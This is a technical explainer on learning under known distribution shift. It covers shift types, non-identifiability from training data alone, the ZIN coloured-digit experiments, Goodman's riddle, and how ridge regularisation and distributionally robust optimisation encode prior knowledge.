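# Learning under a known test-time distribution shift: what prior knowledge is needed beyond regularisation

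## What does it mean to know a shift before training?

Supervised machine learning fits a function to labelled examples and then applies it to new inputs. A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training examples and the process that produces the inputs the function is later applied to. Such shifts are common. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions self-driving systems that perform poorly in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that are trained on one hospital's data and fail at other health centres. Designers often discover a shift only after the system fails, but sometimes they know about it before training and can state it in a sentence. How a learning algorithm can use that knowledge is less obvious than it seems.

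*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post about work done with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, gives a small example. Someone wants software that recognises dog breeds in photographs. Every husky in the labelled collection stands on snow, but some of the huskies that the software will later have to classify stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled collection equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and "if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, it is a husky". They give different answers only for pictures outside the collection. Most people would find the second rule absurd, but the design of a neural network probably does not favour the first.

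### Why the usual guarantee needs the two distributions to match

Write X for the input (a photograph) and Y for the label (a breed). The training distribution P is the joint distribution of X and Y behind the labelled training examples, and the test distribution Q is the one behind the test examples. Many papers call them source and target. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, say 0 for the right breed and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a function f under P, written R_P(f), is its average loss over everything that P can produce. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has P itself, only n examples from it. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average over the examples,

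(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Many functions can reach the same low value, as the two husky rules do, so the choice between them must depend on something else. Regularisation, in the broad sense, is any preference among functions that fit the training data, whether it comes from an explicit penalty on complexity or is a side effect of the optimiser or the network's architecture. Prior knowledge is information about the task or the shift that the labelled examples do not contain. Regularisation can reflect prior knowledge, as when a designer has good reason to believe that the simpler function will keep working, but the penalty by itself contains no information about Q.

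The case for ordinary training rests on a guarantee that low error on enough training data means low error on new data. Its core is a concentration inequality. For a function fixed in advance and n independent examples from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, as Pons-Moll (2019) gives it in lecture slides on machine learning, limits the chance that the error on the sample misses the true error by ε or more:

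probability ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 photographs and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. So a classifier that mislabels 1% of those photographs almost certainly mislabels less than 3% in general. When training uses the data to choose the function, the same reasoning applies, but the bound has to hold for all candidate functions at once, which takes more data.

The catch is in the words "in general". The true error in the inequality is the error under the distribution that produced the sample, which is P. Rosasco's lecture notes on statistical learning theory put this among the assumptions at the start: the examples are independent and come from one fixed, unknown distribution. If Q equals P, the bound covers the test data too. If it does not, there is an extra term, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

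R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f).

More data from P helps to estimate the first term on the right but does not reduce the second, which is the error added by the change in distribution. Suppose that huskies make up a tenth of the test photographs, that half of them stand on grass, and that nothing else has changed. The white-pixel rule makes no errors under P but gets one test photograph in twenty wrong. Ten million more training pictures of huskies on snow would not change that error rate.

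The guarantee extends a little further. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers training data from several environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions and marked as such. If the test environment is a random draw from the same pool as the training environments, and only average error matters, ordinary training is still the best choice for a designer who knows nothing else. This result does not cover a designer who knows of a specific shift, because that designer has additional information. Arjovsky calls the general problem, with no stated link between training and test data, "unsolvable without assumptions".

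### The kinds of shift

One can factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given an input, or into the distribution of labels and the distribution of inputs given a label. The standard names for distribution shifts mostly indicate which of these factors changes between training and test.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | What changes | In the dog classifier |
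|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Labels given the input | The mix of inputs | Owners send in more pictures from after dark |
| Label shift | Inputs given the label | The class proportions | A sled-dog club adopts the software, and half the pictures now show huskies |
| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | Labels given the input | A kennel club redraws the line between huskies and malamutes |
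| Subpopulation shift | The rule that fixes the breed | The share of each group | Huskies on grass go from rare to common |
| Support mismatch | Nothing in particular | The range of possible inputs | Dogs appear on beaches, and no training picture shows sand |

Covariate shift is the oldest of these terms in the sources here; *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to Shimodaira in 2000. The usual example, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses, is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, among other names. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

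Defining subpopulation shift requires a distinction between stable and unstable features. A stable feature (also called invariant or core) has the same relation to the label under P and Q, while an unstable (or spurious) feature does not. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the unstable feature, such as huskies on snow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this using two labels per example. The class label y generates the core features, and a second label b generates the spurious ones. The two labels are correlated in training but independent at test time. In the dog example, y is the breed and b is the background. A classifier can fail just because each breed appears on each background at a different rate than in training, even if huskies look the same.

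Support mismatch is a failure of overlap, the condition that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. It creates a problem of definition as well as a practical one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the probability of a label given an input is arbitrary wherever P never produces that input, so there is no old label rule to compare with the new one. The paper therefore matches test inputs to training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compares the labels in each pair. This makes the change in the label rule well defined and possible to estimate, but it requires choosing a measure of distance. That choice determines, for example, whether a husky on grass is closer to a husky on snow or to a greyhound on grass.

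The husky on grass fits most of these headings. If the input is the whole photograph, this is covariate shift, assuming that a husky on grass would always have been labelled a husky. The training data cannot support that assumption because P never produced such a photograph, which makes this support mismatch as well. If the input is only the background, it is concept shift, because grass used to imply "not a husky" and no longer does. If the data are divided into groups, it is a subpopulation shift in which one group's share rises from zero.

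The literature does not define types of shift consistently either. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that covariate shift and label shift overlap as usually defined, and removes the overlap by stipulation. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for test data with environmental features that never appear in training, which is closer to support mismatch. It is also not always possible to tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), choosing between a covariate-shift model and a label-shift model requires further assumptions, such as whether the class causes the features, and the two models tend to give markedly different estimates. Zhao considers the most common mistake in the field to be naming a shift without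 checking whether the part assumed to be stable is plausibly so.

### Shifts that leave a trace in the training data, and shifts that do not

For training a model, the five names matter less than whether the shift concerns a recorded quantity that already varies in the training data, such as the hospital, year, camera type or background. Some shifts are instead specified only by a statement about Q.

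Arjovsky gives a numerical example of a shift with visible signs in the training data. A computer draws a feature X₁ at random, sets the label Y to X₁ plus noise, and sets a second feature X₂ to β times Y plus noise. The coefficient β is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. In both, X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does, so ordinary training produces a model that relies heavily on X₂. If β is −200 at test, that model fails catastrophically. But comparing the two training environments shows that the relation between X₂ and Y differs between them, while the relation between X₁ and Y does not.

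Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, built the same kind of warning into a set of synthetic dog pictures with four breeds and six backgrounds. In one version, 97% of the corgis in the first training environment are on snow, and 87% in the second; the rest are on a beach. At test, every corgi is in a jungle. The percentages differ on purpose, to signal to the learning algorithm that the link between corgis and snow is unreliable. The variation can also occur over time instead of between environments. In a toy experiment in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), the correlation between a feature and the label varies slightly across the training data and then reverses at test.

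Recording which environment each picture came from matters as much as the variation between environments. Pooling the corgi pictures without that record merges the two percentages into one, so they can no longer be compared. Even with the record, 97% and 87% do not imply that the figure will fall to zero. To use the difference between them, a designer has to assume that a relation that varies in training may fail completely later.

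In the husky example, every husky is pictured on snow. Adding a column for the background would not help, because it would hold the same value for every husky. Splitting the pictures by country or by year would not help either, because the proportion on snow is 100% in every part. Zhao makes this point with a toy model in which a shortcut feature agrees with the label with some probability that depends on the environment. If that probability is the same in all training environments, the feature's instability cannot be detected from the data. A shift in which the background stops predicting the breed is therefore defined only relative to the test distribution. The same is true of a shift in which the background still predicts the label but the look of the dog does not. Both shifts are compatible with the same training pictures, and it is impossible to tell which will occur from a sample from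 P, however large.

The 100% matters because it leaves no exceptions to learn from in the husky data. Arjovsky also imagines a classifier for cows and camels, with cows on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another. The remaining cows are on beaches, so they are exceptions to the background rule. Given unlimited data from even one of those countries, ordinary training would settle on the shape of the cow, which is always right, over the background, which is right only 80% or 90% of the time. With limited data and a large network, it may well settle on the background anyway. Much of the practical literature is about this failure to use evidence that the training data contains.

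### What a designer can know in advance

A shift that leaves no trace in the training data has to enter training by some other route, and "knowing the shift" covers quite different amounts of information. The usual names for learning set-ups reflect this. In domain adaptation, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define it, the learner gets labelled training data plus unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. In domain generalisation it gets labelled data from several environments and nothing at all from the test distribution. The main forms of advance knowledge, very roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

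- A bound on distance: Q lies within some stated distance of P, in whatever direction.
- Unlabelled test inputs: a pile of the photographs that the software will have to sort, without their breeds.
- Class proportions: the share of each breed among the test photographs.
- Several environments: training data in marked parts, between which the unreliable relation varies.
- The name of the unstable feature: "it is the background", usually with a background label on some or all training pictures.
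- A transformation that leaves labels unchanged: a husky is still a husky after someone replaces the snow with grass.
- A few labelled test examples: some photographs from Q with their breeds, either to train on or merely to choose between finished models.

The ranking is loose because the value of each item depends on the shift. Exact class proportions are nearly all a designer needs under pure label shift, but they do not distinguish between the two husky rules if any breed can appear on any background. Some items are also easier to state than to supply to a training algorithm. A designer who says that the background will stop predicting the breed has named an unstable feature, but the algorithm works on pixels and breed labels, which do not identify the background. Someone still has to label the backgrounds, edit them, or find a few pictures of huskies on grass.

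## Can training data alone show how to behave after the shift?

Suppose the designer of the dog classifier collects a billion more labelled photographs, and every husky in them still stands on snow. The rule about the dog and the rule about white pixels would still fit the data equally well. A short proof shows that a better learning algorithm would not break the tie either.

Let a world be a pair of distributions, P for training and Q for test, and compare two worlds with the same P. In the first, the label of a test photograph follows the look of the dog, and in the second it follows the background. The second world is far-fetched for dog breeds, but it would be the right one if the labels had come from someone sorting pictures for a winter catalogue. A learning algorithm takes n examples from P, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns a function. Since the examples have the same distribution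 in both worlds, the algorithm has the same chance of returning any particular function in both. Let p be the probability that the returned function labels a certain picture of a husky on grass "husky". The chance of an error on that picture is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least a half in one of them, however large n is.

The argument also works for whole distributions. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two test distributions, and every function f satisfies

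R_{Q₁}(f) + R_{Q₂}(f) ≥ c,

then every algorithm that sees only P has an expected test error of at least c/2 in one of the two worlds.

Statisticians call something identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it. The choice between the two worlds is not identifiable from P, so even unlimited data from P would not settle it. The example of cows on pastures and beaches was different because the difficulty there was a shortage of data.

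*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives a Bayesian form of this argument for statistical models in general. Once the identified part of a model is fixed, the data are independent of the unidentified part. Here P is the identified part and the choice of world is the unidentified part. A designer who knows P and thinks the first world twenty times as likely as the second should hold the same odds after a billion more photographs. The paper adds, however, that if the value of the identified part limits what the unidentified part can be, learning about one gives indirect information about the other. A designer who believes that stable features usually predict better than unstable ones could therefore learn something from how well each feature predicts in training. But the conclusion would rest on that belief, which did not come from the training data.

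### Two processes behind one table

In the husky data the two features coincide perfectly, which might suggest that a few exceptions would solve the problem. They do not if both features are imperfect. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with a label Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two features that are also 0 or 1. X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time and X₂ agrees with it 85% of the time, independently given the label. The training distribution is then:

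| | X₂ agrees with Y | X₂ disagrees with Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ agrees with Y | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| X₁ disagrees with Y | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The data come from two environments in equal parts, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. At least two processes could have produced the data.

- X₁ is stable. A fair coin sets X₁. The label copies X₁ with probability 0.75 and takes the other value otherwise. X₂ then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.
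- X₂ is stable. A fair coin sets X₂, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. X₁ then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

The agreement of X₂ averages 85% in the first process, and the agreement of X₁ averages 75% in the second, so both processes produce exactly the table above. If the unstable relation changes again at test, the rule should use X₁ under the first process and X₂ under the second. A record of the environments would show which process produced the data, because only one of the two relations differs between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that without such a difference it can be impossible to identify the stable part, even with unlimited data.

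The particular percentages are not essential. Lin and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that for any training distribution in which the unstable features are related to the label, there is another process that generates the same distribution but has different stable features. The proof swaps the roles of the features. Write X_v for the stable feature and X_s for the unstable one. The new process draws X_s first, then draws the label from its distribution given X_s, and finally draws X_v from its distribution given both. By the chain rule of probability,

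P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

so the result has the same joint distribution as the original data. In the new process X_s is what produces the label, which makes it the stable feature under the paper's definition (a direct cause of the label). When there are several stable features, it is enough to swap one of them.

The theorem establishes that a second process exists, but it may be less believable than the first. Someone who knows that breed affects a dog's appearance, and that the grass under the dog does not, can dismiss many of these alternatives. That knowledge is not in the joint distribution.

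### The same training run with opposite results

Lin and colleagues also tried this on images. The standard benchmark, Coloured MNIST, uses handwritten digits 0 and 1 in red or green. Digit shape corresponds to X₁ and is stable, while colour corresponds to X₂ and is unstable. They built a second data set, MCOLOR, using the other process, so that colour is stable and shape is unstable. At test time, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

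| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Ordinary training relies mostly on colour in both data sets, because colour is the better predictor in the training data. This works very badly on the first data set and nearly ideally on the second. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) does well on the first and badly on the second. It uses an ordinary trained model to sort the training examples into guessed environments, then looks for a rule that holds across them. This works if the initial model relies on the unstable feature, as it does when colour is unstable. On MCOLOR, where colour is stable, the initial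 model still relies on colour, so EIIL treats shape as the stable feature and accuracy falls to 17.8%. LfF (learning from failure) puts more weight on examples that a simple network gets wrong, and it too does well on only one of the two data sets.

Training accuracy is also nearly the same on the two data sets: 86.4% and 86.3% for ordinary training, 72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL, and 76.7% and 76.6% for LfF. An engineer could not tell from these figures that test accuracy differs by 49 to 66 points between the data sets. Only IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which had the environment labels, does well on both.

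Even a better version of EIIL could not reliably reconstruct the missing environment labels from the examples alone, because a sufficiently free choice of split can make any imperfect feature look unstable. If the digits whose shape agrees with the label go in one group and the rest in another, shape predicts the label perfectly in the first group and is always wrong in the second. Shape then looks unstable even if it is the stable feature. Colour can be made to look unstable in the same way. Lin and colleagues prove that their own framework can discard stable features if the split may depend on the label or on each example individually, and they count EIIL as a case of this. A usable split has to come from other information, such as when or where each example was collected.

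A method without environment labels can still succeed. Ordinary training scored 80.1% on MCOLOR because its inductive bias happened to suit that data set, but the training data could not have shown that it would.

### Knowing the size of a shift without its direction

In these experiments the algorithms had no information about the test distribution. Suppose instead that the designer knows before training that one of the two features will agree with the label only 10% of the time at test, while everything else stays the same. This sounds like very precise knowledge. How much it is worth follows from simple arithmetic on the table (the figures in this subsection are calculations, not results from Lin and colleagues). The test distribution is one of these:

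| At test | If X₁ is stable | If X₂ is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Both features agree with the label | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Only X₁ agrees | 67.5% | 1.5% |
| Only X₂ agrees | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Neither agrees | 22.5% | 13.5% |

If the designer also knows which feature is unstable, the best rule is to predict the opposite of that feature. This rule is right 90% of the time in either world, more often than a rule that relies on the stable feature.

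If the designer does not know which feature it is, one part of the problem is still easy. When X₁ and X₂ have the same value, predicting the opposite value is the better choice in both worlds (22.5% against 7.5%, and 13.5% against 8.5%). When they differ, the two worlds call for opposite answers. Let the rule follow X₁ with probability p in those cases and X₂ otherwise. Its accuracy is

0.25 + 0.65p if X₁ is stable, and 0.90 − 0.75p if X₂ is stable.

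Raising p increases accuracy in one world and reduces it in the other. The worse of the two accuracies is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.65/1.40, or about 0.46. Both are then about 55%, compared with the 50% that a coin toss guarantees. No other rule has a better guarantee, and neither does any learning algorithm trained on P, because its training examples have the same distribution in both worlds.

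So a designer who knows the exact size of the shift, but not which feature it affects, can guarantee accuracy about five percentage points above guessing. It is much better to know which feature is unstable, even without knowing how it will behave at test, because the designer can ignore it and get 75% or 85% from the stable one. Not knowing which feature is unstable matters less when the shift is milder. If the unstable feature becomes pure noise, agreeing with the label half the time, the best guarantee is about 65% for a designer who doesn't know which feature it is, compared with 75% or 85% for one who does.

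### Which conditions can training data test?

The examples so far show that training data can be insufficient, but sometimes it is enough. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, try to distinguish the two cases. They start by observing that many models do well on test data that look very different from their training data, although the standard theory, which bounds test error using some measure of the distance between P and Q, rarely guarantees this.

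In their set-up the learner has a collection of feature maps, which are ways of reducing an input to the aspects that might matter. For the dog classifier, one map could keep only the dog and another only the background. The learner picks a map and then labels each test input by a vote among the training examples closest to it after the reduction. A good map has three properties:

- Source-preservation: the best possible accuracy on the training distribution is as high after the reduction as before it, and the regions with different labels stay clearly apart.
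- Contraction: every test input lands close to some training input.
- Bayes-unification: when a test input and a training input land close together, the best label for both is the same.

The paper assumes that at least one map in the collection has all three properties. If such a map is known, enough labelled training data bring the error under Q as close as desired to the lowest possible error. The map is hard to find because training data can be used to test only source-preservation, which depends on P alone. The other two properties relate training inputs to test inputs. Unlabelled test inputs would make contraction testable too, but Bayes-unification also depends on the test labels.

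With every husky on snow, both the dog map and the background map can pass the source-preservation test. If one in five huskies stood on grass beside dogs of other breeds, the background map would lower accuracy on the training data, and the learner could rule it out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove two general theorems about this. If every map that passes the test also has the other two properties, training data suffice (given a technical limit on the complexity of the collection). If some map passes without having them, any learner that succeeds on the original problem fails on another whose training distribution is as close to the original as one likes. The second problem still has a good map, but at arbitrarily large sample sizes the learner has at least a one in four chance of an error rate more than 25 percentage points above the best possible.

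The condition in the first theorem depends on Q, so a designer with only training data can list the maps that pass the test but cannot check that all of them will keep working. The starting assumption is also fairly strong. It excludes the coloured digits at 10% agreement, because the same image can have one best label in training and the opposite one at test, and no feature map can fix that.

### Goodman's riddle

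Philosophers have studied a close relative of this problem since the middle of the twentieth century. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two statements give different predictions for emeralds first observed after that date. Goodman asked which regularities people may project, meaning extend to new cases, and why. Philosophers still propose answers. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), for example, identifies the projectible statements with a science's current best models.

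Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the starting vocabulary. The definition of "grue" mentions a date for someone who starts with "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the riddle with a classifier for cats and dogs. In every training image the top-left pixel is red. One rule looks at the animal. Another gives the same answer if the pixel is red and the opposite answer if it is not. Both fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about every test image where that pixel is yellow. They propose preferring rules that use few features, which favours "cat" over "cat, unless the pixel changes" and "green" over "grue". They prove that such a rule, if it fits enough training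 data, also works under any Q that matches P on the features used by either the learned rule or the true one. The learner knows which features its own rule uses, but it still needs knowledge of Q to tell whether Q matches P on them. The preference also doesn't help with the huskies or the coloured digits, where each rival rule uses a single feature.

Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, argues that dataset shift belongs to this general problem of induction, and that people's confidence in a projection comes from background knowledge. He predicts that people would be much less confident if they saw the same numbers with meaningless names instead of the familiar ones. Few readers of the table for X₁ and X₂, for example, would have a view on which feature is stable until someone mentions shape and colour.

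He also contrasts the coins in a pocket, which might all be silver until someone adds a copper one, with emeralds, which are all green and which nobody can make blue. The link between huskies and snow is like the one between the coins and silver, since an owner can walk a husky onto a lawn. People know this from other experience of dogs and lawns, but a neural network that receives only pixels and breed labels from the husky collection lacks that information.

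### Is this only a worst case?

It is reasonable to object that the second world in each of these arguments is contrived. Most classification tasks are not about winter catalogues, and a method that does well in nearly all realistic worlds should not be rejected because it fails in a strange one. But "nearly all" implies a probability distribution over worlds, and the designer needs a source for that distribution.

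In the coloured-digits example, suppose the designer knows about the 10% agreement and gives each world a probability of one half. The best average accuracy is then 57.5%, hardly more than the 55% guarantee. If the designer is instead 90% sure that shape is the stable feature, and is right to be that sure, the average rises to 82.5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the extra 25 points come entirely from the designer's belief. But if shape is the unstable feature, the rule chosen with 90% confidence is only 15% accurate.

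A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely cannot use training data to predict the labels of new inputs. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this with a counting argument. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data reveal the labels of m inputs. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and for any other input, equal numbers of them give each label. The learner therefore still assigns each label a probability of 1/k on every new input, however many examples it has seen. In the paper's example, there are 19 inputs and 19 labels, and the data show that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0.

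On its own, this is weak evidence about practical machine learning, because almost all of those functions are noise that nobody expects to meet. The argument from two worlds is narrower and harder to dismiss, because it needs only two plausible candidates. A task in which colour matters more than shape is plausible, such as judging whether a tomato is ripe.

Another reply is that the distribution over worlds can come from experience. Shape, for example, has been the stable feature in most past vision tasks, so it probably is in this one. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to this as well. A sequence of past tasks is itself training data, and without some initial preference it supports every possible next task equally. This matters more for the foundations of learning than for a designer, who already has plenty of preferences. Past tasks are a good source of information for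 the designer, but they count as prior knowledge because they come from outside the labelled examples.

Useful background knowledge can be built into an algorithm without being expressed as explicit probabilities. Corfield gives examples, such as the fact that a slightly rotated digit is still the same digit, and asks whether Bayesian researchers have limited themselves by requiring explicit probabilities.

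Ebtekar and colleagues propose to answer this with a preference for short programs, where a program's length depends on the information the learner already has. The two processes behind the coloured digits differ only in which feature comes first and in a few constants, so without prior information their programs are almost equally short. Under this proposal, a learner could strongly favour one of them only because of what it already knew about shapes and colours.

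## What can regularisation contribute, and where does it stop?

When several functions fit the training data equally well, regularisation chooses between them by a criterion such as small coefficients or a short description. That criterion is the same whichever shift the designer expects, so regularisation helps after a shift only if the chosen function happens to rely on the stable feature. Such ties are common in practice. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with equivalent training performance often diverge on deployment data.

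### A penalty on two coefficients

In a small example, two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training. The label is x₁, and the model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, so any coefficients with a + b = 1 fit the training data perfectly. At test time, x₂ = −x₁ and the label is still x₁, so the best of these choices is a = 1 and b = 0.

The most common penalty is the sum of squares, a² + b². Among pairs that add up to 1, it is smallest at a = b = 1/2, and that model predicts 0 for every test input. Its squared error is x₁², the same as if it ignored both features. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 reaches the same model without any explicit penalty, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in training and every step changes a and b by the same amount. A penalty on absolute values, |a| + |b|, has no unique minimum among these pairs, since it equals 1 for every pair between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

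Now suppose the designer penalises b more heavily and minimises a² + k·b². The minimum is at

a = k/(1 + k), b = 1/(1 + k).

The test prediction is (a − b)·x₁, so the squared test error is

(2/(1 + k))² · x₁².

The test error is x₁² at k = 1 but only 4% of that at k = 9. If the designer is wrong about which feature is unstable and puts the factor of 9 on a instead, the error is 3.24 times x₁². Training error is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to choose k. The factor encodes the designer's prior knowledge that x₂ is less reliable than x₁.

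Equal penalties can also favour one input over another, because their effect depends on the units. If both inputs are lengths in feet and someone converts x₂ to yards, its values become a third as large. The model then needs a coefficient three times as large for the same effect, and the square of that coefficient is nine times as large. This has the same effect as setting k = 9, even though the conversion had nothing to do with the shift. In a photograph classifier, there is also no single coefficient for the background, so the designer has nothing obvious to multiply by k.

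### How strong should the penalty be?

Ridge regression is linear regression that minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Practitioners usually choose λ by checking the error on held-out training data, which estimates the error under P. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out which λ is best under Q instead. Their theory covers large problems with a fixed ratio φ of features to examples.

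One of their results is reassuring. If the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction, and only the distribution of inputs changes, the best penalty is

λ* = φ/SNR,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. With 500 features, 1,000 examples and an SNR of 5, λ* is 0.1 for any test distribution of the inputs, so the designer can tune λ as usual. Patil and colleagues add that coefficients of this kind are generally unrealistic.

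For fixed coefficients, the best penalty can depend on the shift, and it can be negative. Suppose that there is one feature x, that y = βx without noise, and that x² averages s in training. The ridge coefficient is then βs/(s + λ). Without a shift, the best λ is 0. If the effect of x doubles at test, the best λ is −s/2, which gives a coefficient of 2β. If the effect halves, the best λ is s. The training data are identical in all three cases.

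Patil and colleagues prove much more general versions. With fewer features than examples and almost no noise, a change in the true coefficients can make the best λ negative, as the doubling does here. With more features than examples, a change in the inputs alone can make it negative. If the training inputs vary equally in every direction and there is no noise, the best λ is negative when the test inputs vary more than average along the direction of the true coefficients. A model with more features than examples already shrinks its coefficients at λ = 0, because it takes the smallest ones that fit, and a negative λ undoes some of the shrinkage.

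They also tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each model learned from 64 images to predict a digit's numerical value from 1,000 random features of the image, and only the test set changed.

| Digits missing from the test set | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

The best penalty falls steadily and then jumps to its highest value. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the ones weakens the alignment that produced the negative values, but this would have been hard to predict. They found each λ by minimising the error on the shifted test distribution, and they do not address how to choose it without that information. Their theory also assumes that training inputs vary in every direction, which rules out exact ties such as x₁ = x₂.

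### Preparing for every distribution near P

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) seems better suited to a known shift. It minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within some distance r of the training data, so a designer who knows that Q is within r can use that fact directly. A common choice of distance is the type-I Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

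For some balls, DRO reduces to ordinary training with a norm penalty. Take a linear model with coefficient vector w and absolute error, and let the inputs move while the labels stay fixed. Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most ‖w‖·d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and a move along the direction of w achieves that maximum. If the inputs can move by r on average, with no other limit, the worst-case loss is

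average training loss + r·‖w‖.

In the two-feature example, this penalty treats x₁ and x₂ alike. If m is the average size of x₁ in training, the real shift moves x₂ an average distance of 2m, from x₁ to −x₁. For r below about 1.41m, DRO picks a = b = 1/2. For larger r, including any r large enough for the ball to reach the real test distribution, the penalty outweighs the fit and DRO picks a = b = 0. Both models predict 0 at test. A correct bound on the distance does not help, because any ball that reaches the test distribution also contains distributions in which x₁ changes sign and x₂ stays the same.

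The result is different if the distance counts a change in x₂ as only a third of its actual size. The penalty becomes r·√(a² + 9b²), and a ball with r = 2m/3 is enough to reach the real test distribution. DRO then picks a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the same model as with k = 9. The designer's knowledge about x₂ has entered through the definition of distance. (Group DRO takes the worst case over labelled groups instead of a ball, which requires labels for the unstable feature and, in large networks, strong regularisation.)

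The penalty depends on the type of ball. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Duchi and colleagues in which a ball based on f-divergences, a family of measures that compare probabilities, is approximately equivalent to a penalty on the variance of the loss. With the usual divergences, such a ball around a training sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample, so it would never include a husky on grass. Sometimes the penalty has no effect, as when a newsvendor orders stock before knowing demand and pays for every unit short or left over. The steepest rate at which the loss can rise with demand is the same for every order, so the worst case over an unrestricted Wasserstein ball adds the same amount to the expected loss of each order, and DRO makes the same choice as ordinary training.

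Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a newer method. The designer sets an acceptable training loss, a little above the minimum, and the method looks for the decision whose loss rises above that level as slowly as possible with distance from the training data. Their upper bounds on the excess loss under Q contain these terms, besides others of the same kind for both methods:

- DRO: L × (distance from Q to the ball) + (the extra worst-case loss within the ball)
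- Robust satisficing: k_τ × (distance from Q to P) + ε

L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change, k_τ is the smaller rate that robust satisficing achieves, and ε is the extra training loss it allows. For ordinary training, the expression is L times the distance from Q to P, with no second term.

A better bound can still lead to the same decision. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity z always equals 1 in training, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Ordinary training gives x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Compared with x = 1, this reduces the loss from 2 to 0.2 if z moves to 3, but increases it from 0.5 to 0.8 if z moves to 0.5.

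Training data alone give no principled way to set the strength of DRO or robust satisficing, so Li and colleagues supplied both methods with the same partial knowledge of the shift. In their first test, a newsvendor problem with two products, they supplied the size of a change in demand but not its direction, and simulated 500 random directions. Robust satisficing generally had higher losses than both DRO and ordinary training. DRO's advantage over robust satisficing came from ordering more of the second product, for which each unit short cost 5, compared with 3 for the first. The larger order saves a lot when demand for the second product rises, but loses money when demand rises mainly for the first.

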